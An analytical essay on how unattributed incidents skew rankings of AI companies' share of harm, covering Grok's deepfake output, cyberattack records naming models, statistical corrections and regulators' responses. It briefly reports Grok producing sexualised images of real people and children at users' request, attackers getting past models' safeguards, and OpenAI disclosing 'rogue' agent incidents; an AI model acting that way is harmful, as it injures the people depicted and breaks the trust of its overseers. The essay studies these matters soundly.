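Missing names distort the picture when some parties are easier to name than others, as is the case with AI. A company that logs what its users do can report that a hacker used its model, but the maker of a model that people download and run on their own computers usually has nothing to report. Nobody can yet calculate how much this inflates the big companies' apparent share of the harm, because that would require knowing how often each party goes unnamed. However, the databases contain enough information to calculate the smallest and largest share a company could have.

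### When missing names mislead

Suppose a database records 1,000 incidents. Firm A's tools caused 200 of them, and many other tools, mostly anonymous, caused the other 800. If investigators name the tool in half of A's incidents and half of the others, A will have 100 of the 500 named incidents, or 20%, which is its true share. Losing half the names makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it for or against anyone.

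Now suppose investigators name A in 90% of its incidents and the other tools in only 30% of theirs.

| | Incidents caused | Named | Not named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| Other tools | 800 | 240 | 560 |
| Total | 1,000 | 420 | 580 |

A now has 180 of the 420 named incidents, or 43%, more than double its true share. In general, if a party causes a share *s* of the incidents and has an identification rate of *p*, its share of the named incidents is

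*s* × *p* ÷ (the sum of *s* × *p* over all parties).

For A, this is 0.2 × 0.9 ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.18 ÷ 0.42.

The bias depends on the ratio between the identification rates, not on how high they are. If investigators named A in 45% of its incidents and the other tools in 15% of theirs, A would still account for 43% of the named incidents. Investigators could therefore identify many more tools without reducing the bias. A change in one tool's rate can also create a false trend. If A's developer began publishing reports on its misuse, and A's rate rose from 45% to 90% while the others' stayed at 30%, A's share of the named incidents would rise from 27% to 43%, making it look more dangerous even though it had done no more harm.

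The identification rate combines the chance that a harm reaches the database with the chance that someone then identifies the responsible party. If the other tools had caused 1,600 harms and only half had reached the database, A's true share would be 11%, but the table would be the same and A's share of the named incidents would still be 43%.

Someone using a real database sees only the 180 incidents attributed to A, the 240 attributed to others and the 580 with no party named. A's share of the total is 18% if it caused none of the 580 and 76% if it caused all of them. The gap between these bounds always equals the share of incidents with no party named, here 58 percentage points. If investigators name A at least as readily as they name the others, A's true share cannot be higher than its share of the named incidents, which narrows the range to between 18% and 43%. This assumption is reasonable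 for a famous company with a distinctive product, but it has to be justified in each case.

### Grok and 87% of the files

In August 2026 Resemble AI, a company that sells deepfake detection software, reported that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had produced 87% of the AI-generated files connected to deepfake attacks in the first half of the year. According to Tom's Guide's *Researchers tracked 821 deepfake attacks*, Resemble reviewed 1,760 news reports and found 821 attacks, with at least 15,736 documented victims and about 3.46 million synthetic images, videos and audio files. The 87% covers only files that Resemble could both count and tie to a particular tool.

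Tom's Guide does not explain where the Grok files came from, but the numbers suggest a single source. Grok's share, 87% of 3.46 million, is 3.01 million. In January, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, estimated that Grok had produced 3,002,712 sexualised images in about eleven days. This estimate would account for nearly all of Grok's share. Resemble knew of it, because Resemble AI's *The Deepfake Watchlist* (2026) cited it in the bulletin for the week before the report came out. The match could still be a coincidence if Resemble traced far fewer than 3.46 million files and calculated its percentage from that smaller number.

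CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 images and extrapolated to the 4.6 million that Grok generated over the period (Engadget, *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*). An AI-assisted analysis classified 12,995 of the 20,000, or 65%, as sexualised (The Decoder, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*). Random sampling error would change the estimated total of sexualised images by only about 30,000 either way. The sample also starts on 29 December, so some of the images fall outside the first half of 2026.

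The definition of "sexualised" matters much more than sampling error. CCDH counted any image of a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, The New York Times, 2026). If a woman asked Grok to put her in a swimsuit in her own photo, the resulting image would count. CCDH did not assess whether people had consented to the edits, according to *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* (Particle.news). Yet a machine-written summary on the OECD's incident monitor, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), describes all three million images as non-consensual.

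The New York Times made a narrower estimate. Its reporters ran two AI models over 525,000 of Grok's images, one to find women and one to judge whether the image was sexual, and then checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that Grok had produced 1.8 million sexualised images of women. Using that figure instead of CCDH's three million would lower Grok's share of the files from 87% to about 80%, which would still be the largest share.

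It is harder to say whether Grok would still lead in a complete count. Grok posted these images from a public account on the social network X, where an analytics company could collect them. Nobody can do that with images that people make privately in "nudify" apps, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. Marsh's *Sexualized images on X* argues that the problem on X goes "much further than Grok", and adds that X blocked his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, from researching it. If other tools made another 2.5 million images that Resemble could not count or trace, Grok's share would fall to about half.

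But the count also leaves out much of what people did with Grok. Conger and colleagues found that users could still generate sexual content in private on Grok's own app and website, which X's January restrictions did not cover. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports the Internet Watch Foundation's finding that people had used the app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13. Because the count misses private images from both Grok and other tools, a full count could raise or lower Grok's share.

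The Tom's Guide headline presented this share of files as a share of attacks. It mentioned the 821 attacks and said Grok "was linked to most of them", which would mean at least 411. Only 137 of the 821 involved non-consensual sexual imagery, so Grok would also have to be linked to hundreds of scams, political fakes and other attacks. If Resemble counted the January images as one attack, that event makes up 87% of the files but about 0.1% of the attacks. Riverfront Times first described the figure correctly, but its fifth paragraph called Grok "responsible for the majority of the world's documented deepfake harm".

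The number of files is a poor measure of harm in any case. *The Deepfake Watchlist*, a weekly bulletin by Resemble's chief executive, covers a lawsuit by a Wyoming woman whose stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 abuse images from her childhood photos (Ahmed, 2026). It also covers investment scams that impersonated the Australian prime minister and nine other public figures and cost victims A$7.4 million. The scammers may have needed only a handful of videos, and Ahmed does not name the tool that made them. The scams would barely register in a ranking by files and would come far ahead in a ranking by money, but neither ranking would reflect how badly the Wyoming woman was hurt.

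Counting attacks instead also has problems. Resemble AI's *Q3 2025 Deepfake Report* (2025) gave 2,031 unique incidents for one quarter, but the company's *The 2025 Deepfake Threat Report* (2026) gave only 1,567 unique incidents for the whole year, out of 3,253 reported. Resemble presumably became stricter about merging duplicate stories. Some attacks also never become public. Resemble found just 15 cases of corporate deepfake fraud in the first half of 2026, and suggests that companies keep quiet to protect their reputation and avoid regulators. As a result, any tool that fraudsters prefer for deceiving companies will look less harmful than it is.

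### Which models get named in cyberattacks

Records of cyberattacks show more clearly how a model comes to be named, because they separate what investigators saw from what they inferred. The website *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 289 attacks since January 2023 in which, according to published reports, the attackers used AI or are credibly suspected of using it. The security writer Daniel Miessler built the website to find out how much attackers use AI and which tools they choose (*Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, Miessler, 2026). He says he has surely missed some attacks and got others wrong.

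The website names a model in 119 of the 289 attacks, or 41%. The other 170 could involve any company's model, so the upper and lower bounds on any one company's share of the attacks are 59 percentage points apart.

Each attack has one of three grades for the evidence that the attackers used AI. "Confirmed" (146 attacks) means that the model's provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that they did and has evidence such as the provider's records, recovered prompts or malware that calls a language model. "Strong" (110) means that a credible security firm or agency inferred AI use from traces such as code comments that look machine-written. "Suspected" (33) covers thin or second-hand evidence and attackers' boasts.

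These grades are sensible for deciding whether AI played a part, but misleading for ranking companies. A provider's own records are one of the main ways a case gets graded "confirmed", and they exist only if the attacker used a model through a provider's service. When attackers run a model on their own hardware, the case will more often be graded "strong", because investigators have only the code to go on. A researcher who kept only the confirmed cases would have better evidence that AI was involved, but probably a more biased sample of whose models were used.

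The entries from 2024 fit this pattern. Of the 27 attacks that year, eight have "ChatGPT" in their entry names, and all eight are confirmed. Five of those date from February 2024, when OpenAI announced it had closed accounts belonging to five state-linked hacking groups. None of the 27 names includes an open-weight model. An entry's name need not include the model, so this is only a rough guide. But entries about cloned voices and fake video calls, such as the impersonation of the head of the password company LastPass, do not include a tool in their names either, even when the attack is confirmed.

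A provider with logs can study misuse of its own service in detail. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, analysed 832 malicious actors on its service and found that 54 had used AI to move deeper into a network they had already broken into. The share posing at least a medium risk rose from 33% to 56% between one half-year and the next. No outsider could produce such figures for a model that runs on the attackers' own machines.

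The comparison also suggests that even a well-monitored company's identification rate is low. Anthropic found 832 malicious actors on one service, seven times the number of attacks for which Miessler's website names any model. The two numbers measure different things, since many of those actors may never have completed an attack. Still, most misuse that providers detect evidently never becomes a public incident in which the model is named.

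Providers also choose what to publish. In September 2026, Anthropic described how a Russia-linked group had used Claude in a campaign against more than 20 government, intelligence, diplomatic and defence organisations. Martin (2026) notes in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that the company did not give broader figures on how much misuse it detects. Without those figures, a rise in published cases could mean more attacks, better detection or a decision to publish more. A company that looks hard for misuse and publishes what it finds will also appear in more incidents than a rival that does neither. Similarly, carmakers whose vehicles transmit crash data automatically can end up reporting more crashes.

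Researchers tend to discover attackers' use of open-weight models through the attackers' mistakes. The security firm CrowdStrike studied four hacking groups that had used versions of Claude and of the open-weight models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. All four had left their AI infrastructure publicly accessible on web servers, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarises a report in WIRED. This let the researchers see which models the groups were running.

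In another case, OpenAI uncovered a surveillance tool that monitored criticism of the Chinese state on Western social media. The tool was believed to run on Llama, an open-weight model from Meta, and OpenAI noticed it only because a developer had used OpenAI's technology to debug the code. The incident now appears on the AI Incident Database's *OpenAI models* page. Catching someone who was apparently using a competitor's model therefore added one incident to OpenAI's total, although its own technology did play a small part.

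CrowdStrike's four groups also provide some evidence against a large bias. Anyone looking at an exposed server can recognise DeepSeek as easily as Claude, yet the models were still largely versions of Claude. Attackers may prefer the best commercial models when they can get past the safeguards, in which case those models' prominence in the records partly reflects actual use. Four groups are far too few to settle this, and attackers careless enough to leave a server open may also be less likely to take the trouble to run their own models.

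### What 14% for OpenAI means

In MIT's tracker, OpenAI's 14% and Meta's 10% are shares of the incidents involving the ten most frequently reported developers, not of all incidents. If those ten are involved in 60% of the incidents in the database, OpenAI's share of all incidents is about 8%.

If "unknown" is one of the ten, as seems likely, and makes up 48% of the group, OpenAI's true share of the group could be anything from 14% to 62%, and Meta's anything from 10% to 58%. Leaving out the unknowns would raise OpenAI to 27% and Meta to 19%. OpenAI's share is therefore 8%, 14% or 27%, depending on the denominator. The records are not enough to establish that OpenAI's technology causes more incidents than Meta's, because the two companies are only 4 percentage points apart and 48% of the group is unattributed.

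The same doubt applies to trends in the tracker. MIT found that incidents associated with OpenAI increased dramatically in 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT. Growing use is the obvious explanation, and it doesn't require any change in identification rates. MIT also reports that OpenAI's share of incidents with a substantial impact on national security has risen every year since 2021. OpenAI's disclosures about state-linked hackers may have contributed to this rise from 2024 onwards, because few of those cases would have become public without them, but they cannot explain the rise in earlier years.

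### Correcting for missing names

The simplest remedy is to keep "unknown" as a row in the ranking and divide by all incidents. In the invented example, firm A would then have 18%, the other named tools 24% and "unknown" 58%, so readers could see that A's full share might be higher than 18%. This works only if editors mark missing names consistently. AIID editors have been replacing "unknown" with labels such as "deepfake technology developers", which makes the unknowns look like a group of known companies.

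Bounds require no guess about who caused the unnamed incidents, but they hold only if the names in the database are correct, and many of those names come from allegations. They also apply only to recorded incidents. If the 1,000 incidents were a hundredth of the harms that occurred, A's share of all harm could be anywhere between 0.18% and 99.8%, a range too wide to be useful. FBI complaint data suggest that a hundredth may be about right for scams.

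Analysts who want a single estimate can use *multiple imputation*, which fills the gaps many times with educated guesses. *Solving the Problem of Unattributed Political Violence* (Bauer, Ruby and Pape, 2017) recommends it for attacks in conflict data whose perpetrators nobody has identified. To apply it here, suppose the 1,000 incidents consist of chatbot harms, where the victim always knows the tool, and deepfakes, where investigators identify the tool in one case out of five.

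| | Named as A | Named as another tool | Not named | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot harms | 175 | 100 | 0 | 275 |
| Deepfakes | 5 | 140 | 580 | 725 |

The analyst first finds that A made 5 of the 145 deepfakes with a named maker, or 3.4%. A computer then randomly assigns each of the 580 unnamed deepfakes, with a 3.4% chance that it goes to A. On average A receives 20, which brings its total to 200, or 20%, the correct share. The computer repeats the process, perhaps 20 times, and the analyst averages the results.

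Filling the gaps several times lets the analyst measure the uncertainty that comes from guessing the missing values. If *W* is the average sampling variance within the *m* completed databases and *B* is the variance of the estimates between them, the total variance is *W* + (1 + 1/*m*)*B*. An analyst who filled the gaps only once would leave out *B*, treating the guessed values as if they had been observed.

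The method works here because the database records the kind of harm. Without that column, the analyst would have to assign A 43% of all 580 unnamed incidents, matching its share of the named ones, and the overall estimate would stay at the biased 43%. Even with the column, the method assumes that among incidents with the same recorded features, the chance of a missing name does not depend on who was responsible. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random", which is confusing because deepfakes can still lack names much more often than chatbot harms do.

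The assumption is doubtful for AI tools. Suppose A stamps a logo on every image, so that the five deepfakes with its name are the only ones it made. Its true share is then 18%, and imputation has wrongly attributed 20 incidents to it. Or suppose A's users routinely crop the logo out, so that investigators identify only 5 of A's 100 deepfakes. Its true share is then 27.5%. The table would look the same in both cases, and the analyst could not detect the problem from the variance formula, which covers only the error that would remain if the assumption were true.

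Imputation can assign an incident only to parties that someone has already named. This is a bigger problem for AI incidents than for many armed conflicts, where analysts usually have a list of the main groups. If hundreds of scammers use a voice-cloning program that no investigator has identified, imputation will attribute its harms to tools that have been named, mostly the famous ones.

Criminologists use the method more modestly. In *Multiple Imputation of the Supplementary Homicide Reports*, Fox and Swatt (2009) estimated characteristics such as the offender's age, sex and race for American homicide records with missing information, including cases with unknown offenders. They did not try to identify the killers. An incident database could similarly estimate how many deepfakes of unknown origin came from commercial services and how many from open-weight models. This would require enough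 identified cases of each type, but investigators find open-weight cases mostly by luck.

None of these methods accounts for harms that no database has recorded. Analysts can estimate how many there are from the overlap between databases, much as biologists estimate a fish population by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in a second. If one database has 400 incidents, another has 300, and 100 appear in both, then the first contains a third of the second's incidents. If it also contains a third of all incidents, there are 400 × 3 = 1,200 in total, and 600 of them are in neither database.

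The calculation assumes that appearing in one database does not make an incident more likely to appear in the other, that every incident has some chance of being recorded, and that analysts can tell when two records describe the same event. The first assumption fails for news-based databases because a famous case gets into all of them, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. The second fails for scams whose victims never notice the AI.

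Miessler's website allows a rough version of this estimate, with publishers in place of databases. Of the 289 attacks it lists, 201 have one independent publisher each and 57 have two or more. A formula by the statistician Anne Chao estimates the number of missing cases as the square of the number seen once, divided by twice the number seen twice. Since at most 57 attacks have exactly two publishers, this gives at least 201² ÷ (2 × 57), or about 350 further attacks that nobody has published. But the formula assumes that each publisher had a chance of finding the same attacks, and only Anthropic can read Anthropic's logs. Attacks that only one company could have seen raise the estimate, so 350 may be too high.

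A better comparison needs databases that collect incident reports in different ways. The non-profit MITRE runs a site where companies can confidentially report voice cloning, tampering with models and other malicious acts, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. These reports could include corporate frauds that newspapers seldom cover. But they would be hard to match to public records if they omit, for confidentiality, the names and dates that show two reports concern the same event.

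Overlap can show that a database misses more deepfakes than car crashes, but not whose tools made the deepfakes. To learn that, somebody would have to investigate each incident in a random sample of the unnamed ones as thoroughly as possible. In the invented example, tracing even 58 of the 580 would give a fair idea of whether A accounted for 3% of them or 40%, provided that the traceable cases resembled those that could not be traced.

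## Do policymakers attend more to harms they can pin on a firm?

Legislators have reacted strongly to deepfakes whose makers nobody could identify, so a harm can get political attention even when no one knows who caused it. But not knowing who caused it does affect who faces an investigation or a fine. Regulators mostly pursue companies they can contact, and when they can't find the person who did the harm, they often turn to the platform that carried it.

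One could argue that regulators need somebody to question, sue or fine, and that incident records name a responsible party mostly when a well-known company made or ran the system. Regulators would therefore concentrate on harms with a named party, even if other harms are worse.

Governments can respond to a harm without knowing who caused it. They cannot fine an unidentified party, but a legislature can create a new offence without knowing who has committed it, and a government can block a website without knowing who owns it. Incident records almost always name the carmaker in a crash and rarely name the tool in a voice-clone scam, but a regulator can demand documents that database editors never see, so it may know names that the databases lack. Even if policymakers could act only against identified parties and had only the databases to identify them, the claim that they attend more to harms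 they can pin on a firm would need separate evidence, because a famous company might attract attention simply by doing more harm.

### How regulators responded to Grok

Around New Year, users of X asked Grok to undress people in photographs, and the chatbot posted the results publicly. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January 2026 and set a deadline of 9 January, according to Crowell's *UK Regulators Move to Curb AI Nudification Tools*. Ofcom announced a formal investigation on 12 January, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s X Probed by UK Over Grok’s Thousands of Sexualized Images* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok Undressing Controversy* lists responses from 11 jurisdictions, including Australia, Brazil, India and the United States.

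The main European and American steps appear below. The dates come mostly from Cyprus Mail's *Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026), Macfarlanes' *X marks the spot* and Duball's *France, UK clamp down on X in nonconsensual deepfake probes*.

| Authority | Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | 8 January | Told X to keep all internal documents about Grok until the end of the year; opened an investigation later that month |
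| Ofcom | 12 January | Opened an investigation into whether X had protected people in the UK from illegal content |
| UK Information Commissioner | 3 February | Announced an investigation into X and xAI |
| French prosecutors | 3 February | Reportedly searched X's Paris office and summoned Elon Musk for questioning |
| California Department of Justice | By early February | Opened an investigation |
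| Irish Data Protection Commission | 17 February | Opened an investigation into Grok's handling of personal data |
| Spanish government | By mid-February | Told prosecutors to investigate X, Meta and TikTok over alleged AI-generated child abuse images |

X changed Grok before any of these authorities reached a conclusion. It limited image generation to paying users on 9 January, and five days later announced that Grok would no longer edit images of real people in revealing clothing. The investigations may have prompted these changes, but so may newspapers, advertisers or the governments of Indonesia and Malaysia, which had blocked Grok in the meantime.

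The investigations have moved slowly. Liz Kendall, the British technology secretary, said in January that Ofcom's investigation "must not take months and months". In October, Ofcom began deciding whether X had broken the law, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Reuters reported findings that Grok was still making sexualised images of people at users' request, even when the users said the person had not consented. In the inquiry's one clear result, Ofcom found that some users could reach pornography on X without proving their age, and X changed its systems to stop this.

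The European Commission's case was still open on 3 December. It rests on the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. The Commission is also examining X's use of Grok in the systems that recommend posts, according to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* (2026). Vergnolle (2026) points out in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that X had already filed three annual risk reports, none of which mentioned Grok. In one of them, X classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". The Commission therefore knew which firm to regulate but lacked the information it needed.

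xAI may have attracted so much attention because it was easy to name, but several other explanations fit the response to Grok equally well. The images were public, they appeared by the million within days, and some of them showed children. Resemble AI linked Grok to 87% of the deepfake files it could count and trace, so a regulator who allocated time strictly by recorded harm would also have started with Grok. Musk's fame and politics may have mattered as well.

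### Warnings to "nudify" companies

A better test would compare Grok with services that do similar harm but whose operators are hard to identify. The closest available comparison is the "nudify" companies that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, warned in 2026. On 19 May that year, the FTC began enforcing the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which requires online platforms to remove intimate images at the victim's request.

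The next day, the FTC sent letters warning 12 nudify companies that they appeared to be breaking the law by giving victims no way to request an image's removal. It did not publish the companies' names, so ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* describes the websites as "unnamed". A week earlier, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had written to 15 large companies, including Alphabet, Apple, Meta, Snapchat and X. The FTC published that list, but those letters were reminders and did not accuse the companies of wrongdoing.

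On the second day of enforcement, the FTC was accusing companies that the public cannot identify and had only sent reminders to the famous ones. The argument that named firms draw more attention would predict the reverse. A party can also be anonymous to some people but not to others. For example, the operator of a nudify site may be unknown to its victims and unnamed in incident databases but still have an email address that a regulator can find.

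An email address may not be enough to collect a penalty, however. The FTC (2026) addressed its letter by email, and the template it published has a space for the recipient's contact details, "such as email address". In the letter, the FTC makes no formal finding but asks the company to get in touch within 48 hours and mentions civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. To collect one, the FTC would have to connect the site to a legal person with money, preferably in a country whose courts will cooperate. While the names stay secret, outsiders can't check whether the 12 sites complied, closed or reopened under another name.

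Grok led to a police search and to inquiries on several continents, whereas the nudify companies received a dozen emails. But this comparison leaves out all action against such sites by bodies other than the FTC. There is also no count of the images those 12 sites made, so it is impossible to say whether they received less attention than their share of the harm warranted.

Some governments have tried to ban the tools themselves, which they can do without naming anyone. An EU ban on nudification tools took effect in the first week of December 2026, according to Vergnolle, who doubts that new rules will help if regulators do not enforce the existing ones. Minnesota passed its own ban, and in July xAI sued to block it as unconstitutional. Masnick, who writes for the website Techdirt, dislikes nudify apps but expects xAI to have a good case because he considers the law far too broad. A law written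 for a whole class of tools has become a dispute with the best-known company it might affect. Someone running an anonymous site has little reason to sue, since a lawsuit would reveal who they are.

### Does disclosure bring scrutiny?

Companies can also make themselves easier to investigate by publishing their own failures. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its AI agents misbehaved, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). That month, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, among other things (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026).

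These events don't show that companies are penalized for being open about their failures. The FTC began its inquiry in the summer, so OpenAI's later disclosures cannot have caused it. Earlier disclosures might have contributed, but the FTC might equally have acted because of the incidents themselves, which could have become public anyway. Measuring a penalty for disclosure would require comparing companies that published their failures with companies that had similar failures and did not publish them. The second group is hard to study because unpublished failures are hard to find.

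A firm can come under scrutiny without disclosing anything. xAI did not have to announce that its chatbot, Grok, was undressing people in images, because anyone on X could see them. The company's later reports helped direct attention to its users. According to Masnick, Beadon and Pfefferkorn, police have arrested a number of people for using Grok to make child abuse images, in some cases after X reported them to the American clearinghouse for such material. Victims are suing xAI over the images, and xAI has sued one of its users. A company accused of enabling abuse may well benefit from naming the person who typed the prompt.

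Companies seem to avoid disclosing AI failures, as one would expect if disclosure carried a heavy penalty. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) analysed 202 privacy and ethics incidents from 2023 and 2024 in the AIAAIC repository and found that developers, and the organisations that used their systems, rarely reported incidents. It also found that few of the incidents led to legal action, which makes fear of regulators less likely to be the main reason for the silence, although companies may fear embarrassment or private lawsuits just as much. The sample contains only incidents that became public, so it cannot show what happens to companies that keep a failure secret.

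### Reactions to harms with no named party

Richards and colleagues supply the main evidence against the argument about names. Since 2023, AIID editors have tagged news reports that contain a response to an incident. Richards and colleagues found 163 tagged reports, covering 48 of the database's 962 incidents. Incidents with no known developer or deployer made up 29% of those 48, but only 9.4% of the whole database. Incidents in which one organisation was both developer and deployer made up 33% of the 48, compared with 45% of the database.

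The numbers are small, since 29% of 48 is about 14 incidents. But if responses were unrelated to missing names, one would expect only four or five, and a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

The main weakness is the response tag. The AIID defines a response as a public official statement from somebody allegedly responsible for developing or deploying the system. An incident with no known developer or deployer can hardly have one, so all 14 incidents must be on the list because editors tagged something else, such as a statement by a victim, a parent or a politician. Richards and colleagues read the tagged reports and concluded that 97% did not meet the definition. Only five were official statements that a developer or deployer made on its own initiative. One was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its launch.

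Editors were looking for company statements, so they had no reason to record public reactions consistently enough for counts of them to be a good measure of attention. An editor might have tagged a senator's comment on an anonymous deepfake because there was no company statement to tag, but left a similar comment on a Tesla crash untagged. This inconsistency alone could produce much of the difference between 29% and 9.4%.

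Timing may account for some of the rest. Editors began tagging responses just as deepfakes were becoming common, so comparing the 48 incidents with a database that goes back many years further may be misleading. If, for example, incidents with no known party made up 18% of those recorded since 2023, they would be over-represented by a factor of 1.6 instead of three. The actual correction should be smaller, because editors also tagged some old incidents, including Tay.

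The number of articles is also a poor measure of attention because it depends on who submits them. One prolific submitter told the researchers that they stopped searching when they ran out of time or when the articles had nothing new. One incident has 28 of the 163 tagged reports, while 25 incidents have one each.

The comparison between individual incidents is more persuasive, because it shows that little may happen even when the parties involved are known. Richards and colleagues looked at incidents in which a government body used a system from a known developer. A third of these involved the police. In one, a man in Chicago spent nearly a year in custody on evidence from ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire by sound, before prosecutors dropped the murder case. Although the developer and user were known in these incidents, the researchers found only one response in the group, which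 concerned changes to facial recognition in Detroit after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit. Editors may have missed other responses, but if a name were enough to attract scrutiny, police departments should have received much more of it.

### The school case in New Jersey

The 2023 case of fake nudes at Westfield High School attracted scrutiny even though it had no known responsible party. The AIID has 21 tagged reports on it, enough to follow the reaction in some detail. One parent first wrote a letter urging others to join together and demand more from the school. A group of parents then met school officials and wrote up the meeting. The local council acknowledged the incident, and British newspapers began to cover it.

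One of the victims, a 14-year-old girl, said that somebody had manipulated photos of more than 30 students. She and her mother complained of a "lack of legal recourse", and she set up a website and a charity for victims. The US Justice Department said existing child pornography laws covered such images, but it could not cite any prosecutions. The mother and daughter lobbied in Washington for a new law. State legislators promised to make it a crime to create or share AI-generated nudes. In Congress, the Democrat Joe Morelle and the Republican Tom Kean Jr. reintroduced a bill against sharing such images without consent, which would also have required AI tools to disclose that their output was artificial.

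Richards and colleagues think that the lack of recourse motivated this reaction and shaped the new laws that people demanded. That is convincing, but the family lacked both proof of who had made the images and a law that clearly made doing so a crime. Even if a boy had confessed on the first day, prosecutors would have had the same difficulty deciding what to charge him with. The legislators in Westfield's case set out to create that offence, so their interest may have had little to do with the lack of an identified culprit.

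New offences help only when somebody identifies the offender. In Thibodaux two years later, the sheriff could charge two boys with disseminating AI-generated images because investigators had found the images and traced them to pupils. The same law would probably have changed little in Westfield, where the police recovered nothing.

Westfield may also have received attention because people respond to victims they can see. The girl could describe what had happened to her, and legislators could meet her. Fame may have a similar effect. In January 2024, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X, where one post gained 47 million views before it was removed. American politicians responded quickly, and Microsoft changed its image generator, Designer, which had been implicated, to prevent further abuse. Swift's fame attracted the politicians, and the link to Microsoft showed where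 a practical fix could be made, regardless of who had typed the prompts.

### Duties on whoever can be found

Legislators who responded to Westfield focused almost entirely on punishing the person who made or shared the images. Richards and colleagues object that this overlooked social media companies, which help hide people by letting them post under false names. Congress addressed platforms directly in the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law on 19 May 2025.

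The Act's criminal part, which applied immediately, forbids anyone to knowingly publish an intimate image of a person without consent, whether the image is real or synthetic. The duties of platforms began a year later, as IAPP's *TAKE IT DOWN Act how to comply as the FTC begins enforcement* explains. They cover websites, apps and online services that serve the public and either exist mainly as a forum for users' content or regularly publish intimate images without consent. Each platform must have a procedure for victims to request removal, and has 48 hours after a valid request to remove the image and any identical copies it knows of.

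Under this arrangement, a girl who finds a fake nude of herself on a social network can have it removed without knowing who posted it or which app made it, though removal does not identify who was responsible. She also has to find the image first, which would have been a serious obstacle in Westfield's private group chats.

The platform duties also cover hosting an image rather than making it, so a nudify app that only sends the finished picture back to its user might have nothing to remove. The FTC alleges in its letters that intimate images appear on the 12 companies' platforms. An operator could perhaps avoid that allegation by deleting its public galleries while continuing to sell the tool. If the user then posted the picture on a social network, the network would have the legal duty to take it down.

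So far, enforcement against platforms has consisted largely of letters and a website for complaints. The FTC (2026) opened the site, TakeItDown.ftc.gov, so that victims can report platforms that ignore a removal request or have no procedure for making one. In September, the FTC was still explaining how to use the site in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). No platform seems to have paid a penalty by then, although the law firm Orrick had described enforcement as "in full swing" in a June article, *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026).

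Individuals have faced the most severe sanctions under the Act. Federal prosecutors had won three cases involving manipulated images by July 2026, according to Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026), which summarises a report by the newsletter Court Watch. Each defendant had targeted several women. Court Watch doubted that the law would be as useful against an ex-boyfriend or classmate who makes images of one person. If Court Watch is right, the criminal provisions work better in cases with many victims, which also give investigators more chances to identify the offender. The defendants were little-known people, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the law is enforced only against famous companies.

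Regulators have moved in the same direction as Congress. In preliminary findings on 3 December 2026, the European Commission accused Meta of letting scam advertisements reach millions of people on Facebook and Instagram. Meta could face a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, according to *Brussels charges Meta over scam ads on Facebook and Instagram* (Stanciuc, 2026). Not every scam advertisement involves AI. In the United States, the FTC asked in September for comments on whether to extend its impersonation rule to advertising systems that may spread such scams, according to Newsroom America. The same month, Ofcom (2026) told technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

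Companies further from the harm could also help limit it. A nudify service needs hosting, a way to reach customers and a way to take payment. In May 2025, MrDeepFakes, one of the largest sites for deepfake pornography, closed and blamed a "critical service provider" that had stopped working with it. The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not seem to impose a duty on companies in these more distant roles, since a card company that processes subscriptions to a nudify app does not host users' content, and neither does an app store that merely sells the app. The FTC did send reminders to Apple and Alphabet, which run the two main app stores, but these were about removing images, not selling apps.

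Sometimes the only party regulators can reach is one that profits from victims' wish to know who harmed them. In October 2026, the FTC (2026) sued the operator of a service for sextortion victims, alleging that the company had misled them into believing it would identify the criminals and end the attacks. A federal court temporarily halted the company's activities. The FTC sued the company over its own alleged deception, not over the blackmail, and the lawsuit could not reach the blackmailers.

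### Attention or sanctions?

The claim that policymakers neglect harms with no named party is too broad. Legislators in New Jersey and Washington took up fake nudes in a case where the police could not establish who had made them. Fake nudes may be an exception, because the victims are often schoolgirls whose families can lobby in person. AI-related investment fraud would be a harder test. Americans reported losing $632 million to it in 2025, but the victims are scattered and often ashamed. If legislators gave it much less attention than equally costly harms by named companies, the broad claim would be somewhat more plausible.

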